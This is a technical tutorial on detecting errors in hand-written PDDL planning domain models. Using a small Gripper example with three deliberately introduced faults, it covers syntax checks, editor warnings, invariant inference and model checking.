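# Finding Errors in Hand-Written Planning Models Before Trusting Their Plans

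## What a planning model is and how it can be wrong

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions before carrying them out. Someone describes a starting situation, a goal and the available actions, and a program called a planner searches for a sequence of those actions that leads from the start to the goal. Engineers have used planners in space exploration, machine tool calibration and urban traffic control, as McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati note in *Engineering Knowledge for Automated Planning* (2017). The same planner could in principle serve all of these, because all its information about rovers or traffic lights comes from the description it reads as input.

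People mostly write that description by hand, usually in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which a committee drew up for a planning competition in 1998. Some researchers instead use a logical language such as the situation calculus. The planner has no second source to check the description against, so a mistake in the description passes into the plan. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, name three ways such a mistake can surface: the planner finds no plan, it produces a plan that will not execute in the real world, or it produces one that executes but is unsafe.

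### The domain model and the problem

PDDL splits the description into two files. The domain model holds what stays the same across tasks, and the problem describes one task. According to the competition manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), the language should express only the "physics" of a domain: which predicates exist, which actions are possible and what the actions do.

Helmert, in *An Introduction to PDDL*, teaches the language with Gripper, a task in which a robot with two arms carries four balls from one room to another. A smaller version is enough to show most of what can go wrong. It has one gripper and two balls in room A, and the goal is to have both balls in room B. The domain model reads:

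```
(define (domain gripper)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types room ball gripper)
  (:predicates (at-robby ?r - room)
               (at ?b - ball ?r - room)
               (free ?g - gripper)
               (carry ?b - ball ?g - gripper))

  (:action move
    :parameters (?start ?end - room)
    :precondition (at-robby ?start)
    :effect (and (at-robby ?end)
                 (not (at-robby ?start))))

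  (:action pick
    :parameters (?b - ball ?r - room ?g - gripper)
    :precondition (and (at ?b ?r) (at-robby ?r) (free ?g))
    :effect (and (carry ?b ?g)
                 (not (at ?b ?r))
                 (not (free ?g))))

  (:action drop
    :parameters (?b - ball ?r - room ?g - gripper)
    :precondition (and (carry ?b ?g) (at-robby ?r))
    :effect (and (at ?b ?r)
                 (free ?g)
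                 (not (carry ?b ?g)))))
```

Words that begin with a question mark are variables, and the word after a hyphen is the type of object a variable can stand for. The predicates are templates for facts: `at-robby` gives the room the robot is in, `at` gives the room a ball is in, `free` means that a gripper is empty, and `carry` means that a gripper holds a particular ball. Each of the three blocks below them is an action schema, which is an action written with variables. Its preconditions are the facts that must be true (or, in other models, false) for the action to be possible. Its effects are the facts that the action makes true or, if marked with `not`, false.

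The problem lists the objects, the initial state and the goal:

```
(define (problem two-balls)
  (:domain gripper)
  (:objects room-a room-b - room
            ball1 ball2 - ball
            hand - gripper)
  (:init (at-robby room-a) (free hand)
         (at ball1 room-a) (at ball2 room-a))
  (:goal (and (at ball1 room-b) (at ball2 room-b))))
```

### States, actions and plans

Most planners begin by grounding the model, which means replacing its variables with objects. The two-ball task has nine ground facts and twelve ground actions. A model that still has its variables is called lifted, and this form lets one short file work for any number of balls. Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati, in *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning*, give the example of a delivery company with *m* packages and *n* locations. Without variables, the model would need *m* · *n* separate facts in place of a single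 predicate.

A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Under the closed-world assumption, any fact missing from the set is false. The initial state above lists four facts, so the other five, including `carry ball1 hand`, are false. A second default is that an action does not change any fact that its effects do not mention. *AI Planning* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2024) calls this the implicit frame axiom. These defaults keep models short, but they also give every omission a definite meaning. If the author forgets a precondition, the model allows the action without it. If the author forgets an effect, the fact stays as it was.

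In the notation of Bercher and colleagues, a ground action has four sets of facts: positive preconditions pre⁺, negative preconditions pre⁻, positive effects eff⁺ and negative effects eff⁻. The action is applicable in a state *s* when

pre⁺ ⊆ *s* and pre⁻ ∩ *s* = ∅,

so that every fact it needs is in the state and every fact it forbids is absent. Applying it gives the successor state

*s*′ = (*s* \ eff⁻) ∪ eff⁺,

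the old state minus the deletions, plus the additions. A plan is a sequence of ground actions that starts in the initial state, in which each action is applicable when its turn comes, and which ends in a state containing every goal fact.

Take `pick ball1 room-a hand`. Its three preconditions are all in the initial state. The action deletes `at ball1 room-a` and `free hand` and adds `carry ball1 hand`, which leaves the state {`at-robby room-a`, `at ball2 room-a`, `carry ball1 hand`}. The robot cannot pick up the second ball now, because `free hand` has gone. It has to make two trips:

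```
1. pick ball1 room-a hand
2. move room-a room-b
3. drop ball1 room-b hand
4. move room-b room-a
5. pick ball2 room-a hand
6. move room-a room-b
7. drop ball2 room-b hand
```

No shorter plan exists. Each ball needs a pick and a drop, and a robot that holds one ball at a time must cross to room B twice and come back once.

### Three faults in Gripper

In Fault A, the author leaves the precondition `(free ?g)` out of `pick`. The planner can then have the robot pick up ball1, pick up ball2 with the same gripper, move, and drop both. All five steps are applicable in the faulty model, but the real robot gets stuck at the second. The correct seven-step plan is still a plan in this model, but a planner that looks for the shortest plan will return the impossible one, because skipping a real constraint makes the plan shorter.

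In Fault B, the author leaves the effect `(free ?g)` out of `drop`. The first `pick` deletes `free hand` and no action restores it, so the gripper can pick up only one ball per task. The two-ball task therefore has no plan, but a task that requires only ball1 in room B can still be solved with a pick, a move and a drop. On Helmert's two-armed robot, the same fault would not show up until a task required moving three balls, because each arm could still pick up one.

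Fault C is a gap in the model's vocabulary. The door between the rooms is locked, but the model has no predicate for doors, so `move` stays applicable and the seven-step plan fails at its second step. Restoring a missing line fixes the other two faults but not this one. Methods for model repair, the automatic correction of preconditions and effects, usually take the list of predicates as given. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) uses a definition in which a repair to an action may only involve existing predicates whose variables are all among the action's own. For `move`, the only such predicate is `at-robby`.

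### Too restrictive and too permissive

A model can only be called wrong by comparison with something else. *Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025) compares a flawed model with the "true" domain, the model that would describe the world correctly for the task at hand. Experimenters have the true domain because they make the flawed model by introducing errors into a copy of it, but a modeller at work does not. Whether an omission counts as an error also depends on the task. If the door is always open, a Gripper model can leave out doors without harm.

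A too-restrictive error makes the model reject a plan that works in the world. A too-permissive error makes the model accept a plan that fails in the world. Fault B is too restrictive, while faults A and C are too permissive. When Lin and colleagues damaged models for their experiments, they sorted the possible edits by the direction in which each one pushes the model:

| Part of the action schema | Leaving out a correct one | Adding a wrong one |
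|---|---|---|
| Precondition | too permissive | too restrictive |
| Effect that makes a fact true | too restrictive | too permissive |
| Effect that makes a fact false | too permissive | too restrictive |

This sorting is strictly correct only for models like Gripper, whose preconditions and goals never require a fact to be false. In these models, an edit from the permissive side can only leave extra facts in the state or remove a requirement, so every plan that works in the true domain also works in the edited one. If an action requires a fact to be *false*, an extra fact can block that action. An edit from the permissive side may then rule out valid plans, and an edit from the other side may allow invalid ones.

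Bercher and colleagues point out that an error that makes a model too restrictive can lead to worse plans, not just prevent the planner from finding one. For example, if the model of a two-armed robot allowed only one ball at a time, the planner would return a seven-step plan when five steps would be enough. Because the plan works, people might never ask why it is so long.

One error can also hide another. In one of the test models that Lin and colleagues made by hand, Gripper lacks `free` in both the preconditions of `pick` (fault A) and the effects of `drop` (fault B). No action requires the gripper to be free, so the missing effect does no harm, and the model accepts every plan that works along with many that do not. If a modeller notices the impossible plans and correctly restores the precondition, this exposes fault B, and the two-ball task has no plan because dropping the first ball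 does not free the gripper to pick up the second.

### When the domain model is not at fault

A faulty domain model is only one possible cause of a failed plan. Shrinah and Eder list the parts of a typical planning system as the domain model, the problem, the planner, the plan, an executive that carries out the plan and a monitor. Faults in several of the other parts can produce the same symptoms as a faulty model.

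If the author forgets `(free hand)` in the initial state, the gripper counts as occupied under the closed-world assumption, and the planner reports that the two-ball task has no plan, just as it does under fault B. The one-ball task distinguishes the two errors, because it has a plan under fault B but none here. If the goal is incomplete and mentions only ball1, the planner returns a valid three-step plan that leaves ball2 where it was.

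Planners can have bugs too. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) compared the established planner Madagascar with a method proved correct by computer and found that Madagascar sometimes wrongly reports that a problem has no solution of a certain length. A modeller could mistake this bug for an error that makes the model too restrictive. A plan validator, which simulates a plan step by step in the model to check whether it reaches the goal, helps to distinguish planner bugs from model errors. If the validator rejects the planner's own plan, or accepts a hand-written plan for a task that the planner reported as unsolvable, the planner is suspect. If the validator accepts the planner's plan but the plan fails in the real world, the error is in the domain model, the problem or the execution.

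How often each part causes a failure depends on the system. *UniDomain* (2025) breaks down the planning failures of a robot system whose domain model was learned from real-world demonstrations. Two thirds of the failures came from outside the domain model. Wrong initial states, which arose when the vision component misplaced or misidentified objects, accounted for 53.4%, and misread goals for 13.3%. In the remaining 33.3%, the domain model lacked an action or predicate that the task needed (fault C). These percentages could come from as few as fifteen failures, and a hand-written model may well fail in other proportions.

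### From a first draft to a proven model

McCluskey and Porteous proposed a scale of four levels for models under development in 1997, and Bercher and colleagues use it in their survey:

- An initial model is not yet syntactically correct and covers only some aspects of the domain.
- A compilable model is syntactically correct, so a planner can read it, but it does not encode the full dynamics of the domain. Gripper without `drop` would be one.
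- A runnable model is syntactically correct and lets a suitable planner solve at least some of the intended problems.
- A proven model satisfies the requirements of the application and is ready for production. The name does not imply a mathematical proof.

Even experts can make mistakes at the first step. The opening example in the manual by Ghallab and colleagues declares a predicate `in` with two arguments and then uses it with one, which breaks the manual's rule that uses must match the declaration. With fault A, B or C in Gripper, by contrast, the planner still reads the file without reporting an error and solves some of the tasks correctly. The modeller then has to find out what separates a model that does this from a proven one.

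Bercher and colleagues require a proven model to have five qualities: accuracy, consistency, completeness, adequacy and operationality. McCluskey and colleagues define these qualities relative to a requirements specification, which may be a formal document or may exist only in the heads of domain experts.

A model is accurate if all its assertions are true of the application. To check an action, McCluskey and colleagues would ask, for each reachable grounding, whether the action is possible whenever its preconditions are true, and whether it then brings about its effects. Fault A fails this test because the preconditions of `pick` can all be true while the gripper is full. Checking only the written lines would miss Fault B, because dropping a ball does make both remaining effects of `drop` true. The false assertion, that the gripper stays occupied, is implied but not written.

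Consistency is a weaker requirement. Some interpretation, intended or not, must make all the assertions true, so a program can look for violations without knowing anything about the application. A `pick` that required the gripper to be both free and not free would be inconsistent. Faults A and B leave the model consistent, because with fault A it would suit a robot with a basket, and with fault B it would suit a gripper that jams after one use. An action that adds a fact together with its negation is a borderline case. *Issues in Planning Domain Model Engineering* (McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati, 2016), which uses an earlier version of the definitions, treats such an action as inconsistent but notes that some planners delete first and add afterwards, which leaves a sensible state. Gripper contains such a case, because a planner can ground `move` with the same room twice. By the successor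 formula, the robot then stays where it is.

For a model to be complete for a given problem, every plan it yields must be acceptable in the application, and every acceptable solution must have a counterpart in the model. The first condition rules out errors that make the model too permissive, and the second rules out errors that make it too restrictive. A complete model can still be inaccurate, for example if it contains a false action that never interferes with the solutions of the required problems.

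A planning language is adequate if it has the expressive power for a complete model. Basic PDDL has no durations, so it is inadequate when the requirements say how long actions take. It is adequate for a locked door, which needs one more predicate and one more precondition. In fault C, the model's author did not use features that the language already provided.

Finally, a model is operational if a given planner can use it to find an acceptable plan within acceptable limits of time and memory. Two complete models of the same domain can differ greatly in this. In work on urban traffic control, McCluskey and colleagues considerably extended the range of problems that one planner could solve just by encoding the model more efficiently. An unchanged model can also stop being operational when the operators change the planner, the machine or even the compiler.

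## Checking the text of the model: syntax, types and warning signs

The easiest checks to run need neither a planner nor any knowledge of the application. A program reads the domain model, and sometimes a problem as well, and reports whatever breaks the rules of PDDL or looks like a mistake. *Detecting AI Planning Modelling Mistakes* (Sleath and Bercher, 2023) lists six kinds of syntax error and five kinds of semantic error that such a program could report, and tests how well existing tools find them. A syntax error is always a mistake, although parsers, the programs that read PDDL files, often accept it. The semantic errors are really warnings, because the line is legal and may be what the modeller intended, so the modeller has to decide whether it is a mistake.

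### Syntax errors

These fragments show each kind of syntax error in Gripper:

```
; Inconsistent parameters: "at" takes a ball, then a room
(at ?r ?b)

; Undefined entity: the model calls this predicate "carry"
(holding ?b ?g)

; General syntax error: without a question mark, b is a constant
(at b ?r)

; Duplicate definition
(:predicates (free ?g - gripper) (free ?g - gripper))

; Cyclic types
(:types ball - item   item - ball)

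; Undeclared parameter: ?g is missing from the list
(:action drop
    :parameters (?b - ball ?r - room)
    :precondition (and (carry ?b ?g) (at-robby ?r))
    :effect (free ?g))
```

A program can find all of these by comparing parts of the file, which is quick even for a large model. To find a cycle among the types, for instance, it starts at each type and moves from parent to parent until it reaches the top of the hierarchy or returns to the type where it started.

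A parser can catch more errors when the author has declared types. *Action Usability via Deadend Detection* (Zhang and Muise, 2020) describes swapping arguments, as in `(at ?r ?b)`, as a common mistake. In the typed version of Gripper, a parser can detect this because `?r` is a room and the first argument of `at` must be a ball. But many models have no types. In the example Gripper model from *PDDLSharp*, a library of PDDL tools, `room`, `ball` and `gripper` are ordinary predicates, and the initial state lists which object is which. Any variable can then stand for any object, so `(at ?r ?b)` is legal. If it is in the precondition of `pick`, the only symptom is that the robot can never pick anything up.

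### Mistakes that parse cleanly

PDDL takes its notation from the programming language Lisp, in which a hyphen can be part of a name. This is why `room-a` is a single name, and why a hyphen introduces a type only if it has a space on both sides. Linköping University's *Troubleshooting*, a help page for a planning course, calls this probably the most common pitfall in PDDL. Suppose the author of the two-ball problem forgets one space:

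```
(:objects room-a -room room-b - room
          ball1 ball2 - ball
          hand - gripper)
```

The author meant to give `room-a` its type and then declare `room-b`, but under the rules of the notation, the line declares three rooms, one of them named `-room`. Nothing else in the file conflicts with this. Since `move` accepts any two rooms, the robot can drive to `-room` and leave balls there. If the goal were only to clear room A, a planner might well produce a plan that does this.

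In other places the same slip changes the types of real objects. Linköping University gives the example of `crate1 crate2 -crate`, followed on the next line by `uav1 uav2 - uav`. A type applies to all the names before it that have no type yet, so this declares five drones, including one named `-crate`, and no crates. The parser in VAL, a set of PDDL tools best known for its plan validator, does not report the missing space. Some planners, however, split `-crate` into a hyphen and a type, as the author intended, so the same file can be correct for one planner and wrong for another.

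Planners differ in other details too. According to the Linköping page, ITSAT and YAHSP3 do not recognise the type `object` unless the author declares it, although other planners treat it as built in. ITSAT can also report that it has parsed the files successfully and then crash, typically because its parser could not handle a negative precondition. If one planner rejects a model, it makes sense to try another before changing the model.

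A different trap lies in actions that mention the same object twice. Moving from a room to itself is harmless in Gripper, but only as long as `move` has no other effects. Suppose the author introduces a predicate `empty` for rooms without the robot:

```
:effect (and (at-robby ?end) (not (at-robby ?start))
             (empty ?start)  (not (empty ?end)))
```

Now `move room-a room-a` both deletes and adds `empty room-a`. The addition takes precedence, so the model marks the room as empty while the robot is in it. If another action locks empty rooms, a plan can lock the robot in.

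Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot (2026), in *A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans*, call such ground actions ill-defined. They think it is generally reasonable to treat these actions as inapplicable, but offer a preprocessing step for people who want the strict behaviour, in which the addition takes precedence over the deletion. A plan that contains such an action may therefore be valid for one tool and invalid for another. The modeller can avoid this problem by adding the precondition `(not (= ?start ?end))`.

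### Warnings and what they cost

The five semantic warnings differ in how much work it takes to find them:

| Warning | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary effects: an action adds and deletes the same fact | `move` from a room to itself | cheap |
| Unsatisfiable preconditions | `pick` requires both `(free ?g)` and `(not (free ?g))` | cheap if the contradiction is in the text, otherwise as hard as planning |
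| Unused elements | the author declares `(locked ?r - room)` and never uses it | cheap |
| Redundant effects: an effect never changes the state | `drop` adds `(at-robby ?r)`, which it already requires | cheap if the effect repeats a precondition, otherwise as hard as planning |
| Immutable predicates: no action changes them | `(connected ?r1 ?r2)` in a map of rooms | cheap |

Many of these warnings are false alarms. The correct Gripper model triggers the first one. The untyped version triggers the last one three times, because no action changes whether an object is a room, a ball or a gripper. Almost any model with a map will trigger it too.

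They can still find errors that types miss. In this version of `move`, the author has confused the two rooms in the precondition:

```
(:action move
    :parameters (?start ?end - room)
    :precondition (at-robby ?end)
    :effect (and (at-robby ?end)
                 (not (at-robby ?start))))
```

Both variables are rooms, so there is no type error. But the robot can only move to the room it is already in, so no task that requires carrying a ball to another room has a plan. The check for redundant effects flags the right line because the effect `(at-robby ?end)` repeats the precondition.

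The expensive cases depend on which states the model can reach. A precondition may look perfectly sensible and still be impossible to satisfy because no sequence of actions ever makes it true. Zhang and Muise test for this with an ordinary planner. To find out whether `drop` can ever happen, they replace the facts it adds with a single new fact and make that fact the only goal:

```
(:action drop
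    :parameters (?b - ball ?r - room ?g - gripper)
    :precondition (and (carry ?b ?g) (at-robby ?r))
    :effect (and (drop-happened)
                 (not (carry ?b ?g))))

(:goal (drop-happened))
```

No other action adds `drop-happened`, so this task has a plan if and only if `drop` is usable. In the correct model, the planner finds a two-step plan, a pick and a drop in room A. The method then restores `drop` and tests the next action schema. Gripper requires three planner calls in total.

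There is no general shortcut, because the argument also works in reverse. Any planning task can be given an extra action whose preconditions are the goal facts. That action is usable exactly when the task has a plan, so a fast test for usable actions would also be a fast test for whether a plan exists. If the new action also adds a fact that nothing else adds, the same is true of a fast test for redundant effects, since that effect changes a state only if the action can happen.

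Zhang and Muise expect most of these tasks to be trivial, since most actions in a draft are usable. Their tool runs as a plug-in for the online editor at planning.domains, whose planning service has strict resource limits. If a call runs out of time, the plug-in counts the action as usable. Its reports of unusable actions are therefore reliable but may be incomplete.

The plug-in reports symptoms as well as causes. Zhang and Muise tried it on a logistics model in which the action for loading an airplane had swapped arguments. The plug-in reported both loading and unloading, because a plane must be loaded before it can be unloaded. They suggest a way to tell the cause from the symptom, but had not yet built it. If a program removes the preconditions of the loading action, unloading becomes usable too, whereas removing the preconditions of unloading does not make loading usable.

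### What parsers and editors report

Sleath and Bercher published 56 flawed models and tested well-known planners and modelling editors on them. No tool found every kind of error, and no tool was strictly stronger than another, so a modeller can catch more errors by running several tools on the same file. In the notes to their dataset, *Experimental Results for the PRICAI 2023 Paper* (2023), they warn that developers may since have fixed some of the gaps. They also report moving some test cases from the syntactic group to the semantic one shortly before publication, so the border between an error and a warning is not always obvious.

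*HDDL Parser* (Yousefi and Bercher, 2025) checks a model while its author types and reports undefined entities, inconsistent parameters, duplicate definitions, cycles and contradictory formulae. It works on HDDL, an extension of PDDL for hierarchical planning, where a planner breaks large tasks into smaller ones. The tool was run on all 33 domains from the hierarchical track of the 2023 planning competition and found critical errors in one, so even a competition benchmark can contain mistakes that a program can find by reading the file.

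For ordinary PDDL, the obvious choice is an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. *PDDL Authoring and Validation Environment for Building end-to-end Planning Solutions* (Dolejsi, Long and colleagues, 2018) describes how the extension underlines syntax errors that a separate parser finds, so what it catches depends on the parser. With VAL's parser, it also warns about unused predicates and about language features that the `:requirements` line should list but does not, according to its documentation, *Planning Domain Description Language Support*. Linköping University tells its students that the extension highlights many errors but not all.

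The extension can also declare an undeclared predicate automatically, which is convenient but risky. If the author wrote `holding` instead of `carry` in the precondition of `drop`, accepting this fix removes the error message and leaves the mistake. The model then has a legal predicate that no action makes true, so `drop` is unusable. The check for immutable predicates would still flag `holding`.

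PDDL treats parameters without a type as having type `object`, so they can stand for any object. Dolejsi proposed a warning for them in December 2020, but the proposal was still on the extension's list of open issues in 2024. VAL's Instantiate tool can help because it lists every ground action. In Linköping University's example game, where an agent hunts a monster on a grid, the list includes actions in which the gold, an arrow or even a grid square moves from one square to another.

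Planners are a poor substitute for these tools. In January 2011, a user of Fast Downward, a widely used planner, reported a problem with files that use an undefined predicate in a precondition or effect, and the report stayed open in the planner's public tracker until March 2025. Planners analyse a model before they search, but *On the Robustness of Domain-Independent Planning Engines* (2019) points out that this analysis covers a limited number of issues, such as symmetries in the search space, and does not cover engineering mistakes.

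Making the file easier to read can help people find errors. In a user test reported in *MyPDDL* (Strobel and Kirsch, 2020), people who had syntax highlighting, which colours the parts of the file by their role, found 36% more errors in a flawed model than people without it.

### The three faults

Fault B, the missing effect `(free ?g)` in `drop`, passes all eleven checks on Sleath and Bercher's list. The file is legal, and `free` does not count as immutable, because `pick` still deletes it. Zhang and Muise's test also misses the fault, because every action is usable when the robot picks up, carries and drops one ball.

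VAL's Analyse tool does better, listing the actions that require, add and delete each predicate. If actions can make a predicate false but never true, it prints that the predicate "decays only". With fault B, `free` gets this label. Predicates in a correct model can get it too. In Linköping University's monster game, `alive` decays only, because nothing in the game brings the dead back to life. But a modeller who reads that grippers can become occupied but never free again should see the problem at once. The label appears even when fault A is also present and hides fault B from the planner.

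Fault A, the missing precondition `(free ?g)` in `pick`, is harder to find. `pick` still deletes `free` and `drop` still adds it, but no precondition tests it. Whether a tool warns that `free` is unused depends on whether it counts these effects as use. Analyse would list no action that requires `free`, but neither label described on the Linköping page ("static" and "decays only") applies.

*Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the closest thing to a warning. In its system, a language model drafts the domain model and a program checks the draft. One check is called "Unusable Initial State Predicate". If the name refers to a predicate that is true at the start but that no action can use, the check would catch fault A, because the initial state contains `(free hand)`.

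A program that looks for predicates that nothing reads would be easy to write. It would have to check goals as well as preconditions, because a predicate such as `delivered` may appear only in the goal. A second simple rule, that every action must require the facts it deletes, would also catch fault A. The correct Gripper model follows this rule, but with fault A, `pick` deletes `(free ?g)` without requiring it. This rule would raise false alarms too, for example about an action that switches off a lamp whether or not it is on.

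Neither rule can detect fault C, the locked door, because the author never thought of the door and the file contains nothing about it that a program could compare with anything else. If the author had declared a predicate `locked` and then forgotten to use it, the check for unused elements would have found it.

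## Checking which states the model can reach: invariants and model checking

The two-ball Gripper task has nine ground facts, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible states. The correct model reaches only 16 of these from the initial state, because the robot is in one of two rooms and the gripper holds at most one ball. Fault A, the missing precondition in `pick`, raises the number to 26, because the gripper can now hold both balls, or hold one and be marked as free. Fault B, the missing effect in `drop`, lowers it to 12, and in six of those the gripper is neither free nor holding anything. A modeller who looks at the reachable states can therefore notice both faults without suspecting any particular line.

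A realistic task has too many states for a modeller to read through, so the modeller needs a way to describe all of them at once. An invariant does this by stating a property that holds in every state reachable from the initial state. A program can derive invariants from the model and show them to the modeller, or search for a reachable state that violates a property the modeller has written.

### How a program finds invariants

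Planners mostly look for one kind of invariant, a group of facts of which at most one can be true at a time. Planning researchers call these facts mutually exclusive, or mutex. A program can prove that a group has this property without visiting any states, by showing that at most one of the facts is true at the start and that no action can increase the number of true facts in the group.

*Concise finite-domain representations for PDDL planning tasks* (Helmert, 2009) describes how the planner Fast Downward finds invariants before it starts to search. The planner uses them to save time, by replacing a group of facts with one variable. In Helmert's example, with two parcels, three cars and a train, the 35 facts allow about 34 billion combinations, while the new variables allow only 11,616. The modeller gets the invariants as a by-product.

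The algorithm starts with a candidate group, tries to prove that its count cannot rise, and enlarges the group if the proof fails. The first candidates contain a single predicate. In Gripper, one of them is `free` for a given gripper *g*. The proof fails for this group because `drop` adds `(free ?g)` and deletes nothing in the group. The algorithm then searches the facts that `drop` deletes for one that could offset the addition. It finds `(carry ?b ?g)` and tries again with a larger group, "*g* is free, or *g* carries some ball".

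An action schema can make a guess fail in two ways. It can be unbalanced, meaning that it adds a fact from the group without certainly removing another. A deletion counts only if the preconditions guarantee that the deleted fact was true, since deleting a false fact changes nothing. The schema can also be too heavy, meaning that it can add two facts from the group at once. The algorithm then drops the guess, because enlarging the group cannot help.

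The larger group passes both tests in the correct model:

- `move` does not touch any fact in the group.
- `pick` adds `(carry ?b ?g)` and deletes `(free ?g)`, which its preconditions require, so the count stays the same.
- `drop` adds `(free ?g)` and deletes `(carry ?b ?g)`, which its preconditions require, so the count stays the same again.

In the initial state, `free hand` is the only true fact in the group. The count therefore never exceeds one, so a gripper cannot hold two balls or be free while it holds one. The check works on action schemas, so it takes no more effort for a thousand balls than for two. The algorithm finished in less than a second on every competition task that Helmert tried.

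With fault A, `pick` still deletes `(free ?g)` but no longer requires it. The first `pick` replaces `free hand` with `carry ball1 hand`, so the count stays at one. The second deletes nothing and adds `carry ball2 hand`, which raises the count to two. The algorithm does not need to try this sequence, because without the precondition it cannot treat the deletion as balancing the addition. The only other fact that `pick` deletes is the ball's position, which does not involve the gripper, so the algorithm cannot enlarge the group to restore the balance and drops the invariant.

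Fault B does not violate the "at most one" invariant. `drop` now removes a fact from the group without adding one, so the count falls from one to zero and never rises again.

*The Automatic Inference of State Invariants in TIM* (Fox and Long, 2011) describes a program, TIM, that tracks individual objects instead of counting facts. For each parameter of an action schema, TIM records which properties the object loses and gains. A gripper goes from "free" to "carrying" in `pick` and back again in `drop`, which makes it a machine with two states. From this, TIM derives that a gripper carries at most one ball and is always either free or carrying something, but never both. The robot is handled separately because Gripper has no object for it, only the predicate `at-robby`. TIM finds that `move` deletes one `at-robby` fact whenever it adds one, and infers that there is always exactly one.

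TIM's correctness proof assumes that every action requires the facts it deletes, and fault A violates this assumption. Under TIM's rules, fault A would make a gripper gain the property "carrying" without losing anything, while fault B would make it lose "carrying" without gaining anything. TIM does not derive invariants from objects that gain or lose properties this way, so either fault would remove all three statements about grippers.

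### Reading a missing or unexpected invariant

Fast Downward includes a script, `invariant_finder.py`, that prints the invariants for a domain model and a problem. The output is hard to read. When Aymeric (2022), in *how to interpret the result of invariant_finder.py*, asked on the planner's mailing list what it meant, the developer Florian Pommerening replied with an explanation that Helmert had given for Gripper. There, the script prints three lines:

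```
{at-robby [0]}
{at 0 [1], carry 0 [1]}
{free 0, carry 1 [0]}
```

The numbers are the positions of the arguments, counted from zero, and square brackets mark the argument over which the script counts. The first line means that the number of rooms the robot is in never rises. The second means that, for each ball, the number of places where it lies plus the number of grippers carrying it never rises. The third line is the invariant about grippers.

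A modeller who knows that a gripper holds one ball at a time should expect the third line and be suspicious if it is missing. Fault B shows up in the opposite way, as a line too many. If no action adds `free`, the algorithm's first guess succeeds and the script has reason to print `{free 0}`. Pommerening explains a line of this kind in another model as meaning that the fact, once false, can never become true again. Following the algorithm through all four versions of Gripper gives a different pattern for each:

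| Model | `{free 0, carry 1 [0]}` | `{free 0}` |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | present | absent |
| Fault A | absent | absent |
| Fault B | present | present |
| Faults A and B | absent | present |

The last row is useful because the two faults together hide fault B from the planner, which finds plans for every task.

Unexpected results can be correct. In Grid, a competition domain in which a robot opens doors with keys, Helmert's algorithm finds that an unlocked door can never become locked. Grid is meant to work this way, but in a model of a building whose doors lock when they close, the same result would mean that an effect is missing.

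An invariant can also be missing from the list even though it holds in the model. The algorithm considers every state in which an action's preconditions are true, including states that the model never reaches. In another example from Helmert, an action moves something from two places to two others. Even if the modeller adds a precondition that the first two places must differ, so that the count cannot rise, the algorithm still classes the action as too heavy. A missing invariant is therefore only a reason to look more closely, although those on the list are proved for the model.

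Fox and Long report that TIM helped them find flaws in published benchmark domains and many anomalies in domains that they and others had written. They give no counts, so it is hard to say how often a modeller would benefit. TIM also infers types from the same analysis. In one of their examples, an untyped `fly` action requires only that the object being flown has a location, so packages can fly as well as aircraft. TIM cannot determine that this is wrong, but it groups packages with the objects that can fly, where the modeller may notice them.

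After spotting a sign of an error, the modeller still has to work out which change to the model will fix it. Bercher and colleagues point out that programs can infer mutexes from a model, but they know of no method that repairs a model so that it satisfies a required mutex or a more general temporal logic constraint.

### Model checking

Some properties do not fit the patterns that these algorithms look for, and a modeller may not want to search their output for the ones that matter. In model checking, the modeller writes the property and a program searches the reachable states for a violation. If it finds one, it returns a counterexample, which is the sequence of actions that leads to the violation. If it visits every reachable state and finds none, the property holds for that task.

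Model checkers were developed to verify software and hardware, and engineers at NASA were among the first to use them on planning models. Penix, Pecheur and Havelund described validating planner domain models this way in 1998. Others checked the models of the Remote Agent, the software that controlled the spacecraft Deep Space 1. These researchers had to translate the model into a model checker's input language, which can introduce new mistakes. Shrinah and Eder, who translated a PDDL model for the model checker Spin, note that their results hold only if the translation is correct.

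A planner can do the same job without a translation, because it also searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a given kind of state. The modeller only has to write the violation as the goal. For Gripper, these two goals each describe something that should never happen:

```
; The hand holds both balls
(:goal (and (carry ball1 hand) (carry ball2 hand)))

; The hand is neither free nor holding anything
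(:goal (and (not (free hand))
            (not (carry ball1 hand)) (not (carry ball2 hand))))
```

In the correct model, neither task has a plan. With fault A, the first task has a plan of two picks. With fault B, the second task has a plan that picks up a ball and drops it. In both plans, the last action is the one with the missing line, although in a larger model the cause may come earlier in the plan.

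PDVer, a tool that Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat presented in 2009, builds on this idea. It generates several planning tasks from a property in linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of states with operators such as G ("in every state from now on") and F ("in some state from now on"). Each task tests how one elementary statement in the property affects whether the whole property is true.

A property can only use predicates that the model declares, so neither method can find fault C, the locked door. But trying to write a property that says the robot never passes through a locked door may reveal the fault, because the model has no predicate for doors.

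### Violations that no planner would produce

Shrinah and Eder object that this kind of checking ignores the goal. Planners return only action sequences that reach the goal, so a model checker that considers every sequence the model allows can report a violation that would never occur in a plan.

They illustrate this with a microwave oven whose door is open. Starting the oven in this state is an error, so a model checker that looks for errors will return that single action. A planner with the goal of heating food would close the door first, because starting the oven with the door open does not produce heat.

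Shrinah and Eder also found a case in published work by Smith and colleagues, who had used Spin to check whether a spacecraft model allowed plans that wasted resources. A plan was supposed to schedule five activities that produce data. The buffer could hold four blocks, and two activities were available to empty it. Spin found a sequence that scheduled both emptying activities first, while the buffer was still empty, and then got stuck after four blocks. Since scheduling all five data-producing activities was also the planner's goal, Shrinah and Eder argue that no sound planner would have returned this sequence.

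A modeller may add preconditions until the report goes away, which can make a correct model too restrictive.

Shrinah and Eder therefore accept a counterexample only if it violates the property, reaches the goal, and contains no shorter sequence that would also reach the goal. To search for one with a model checker, they combine the safety property *p* with the goal *g* in a new property:

*p*′ = ¬(F ¬*p* ∧ F *g*).

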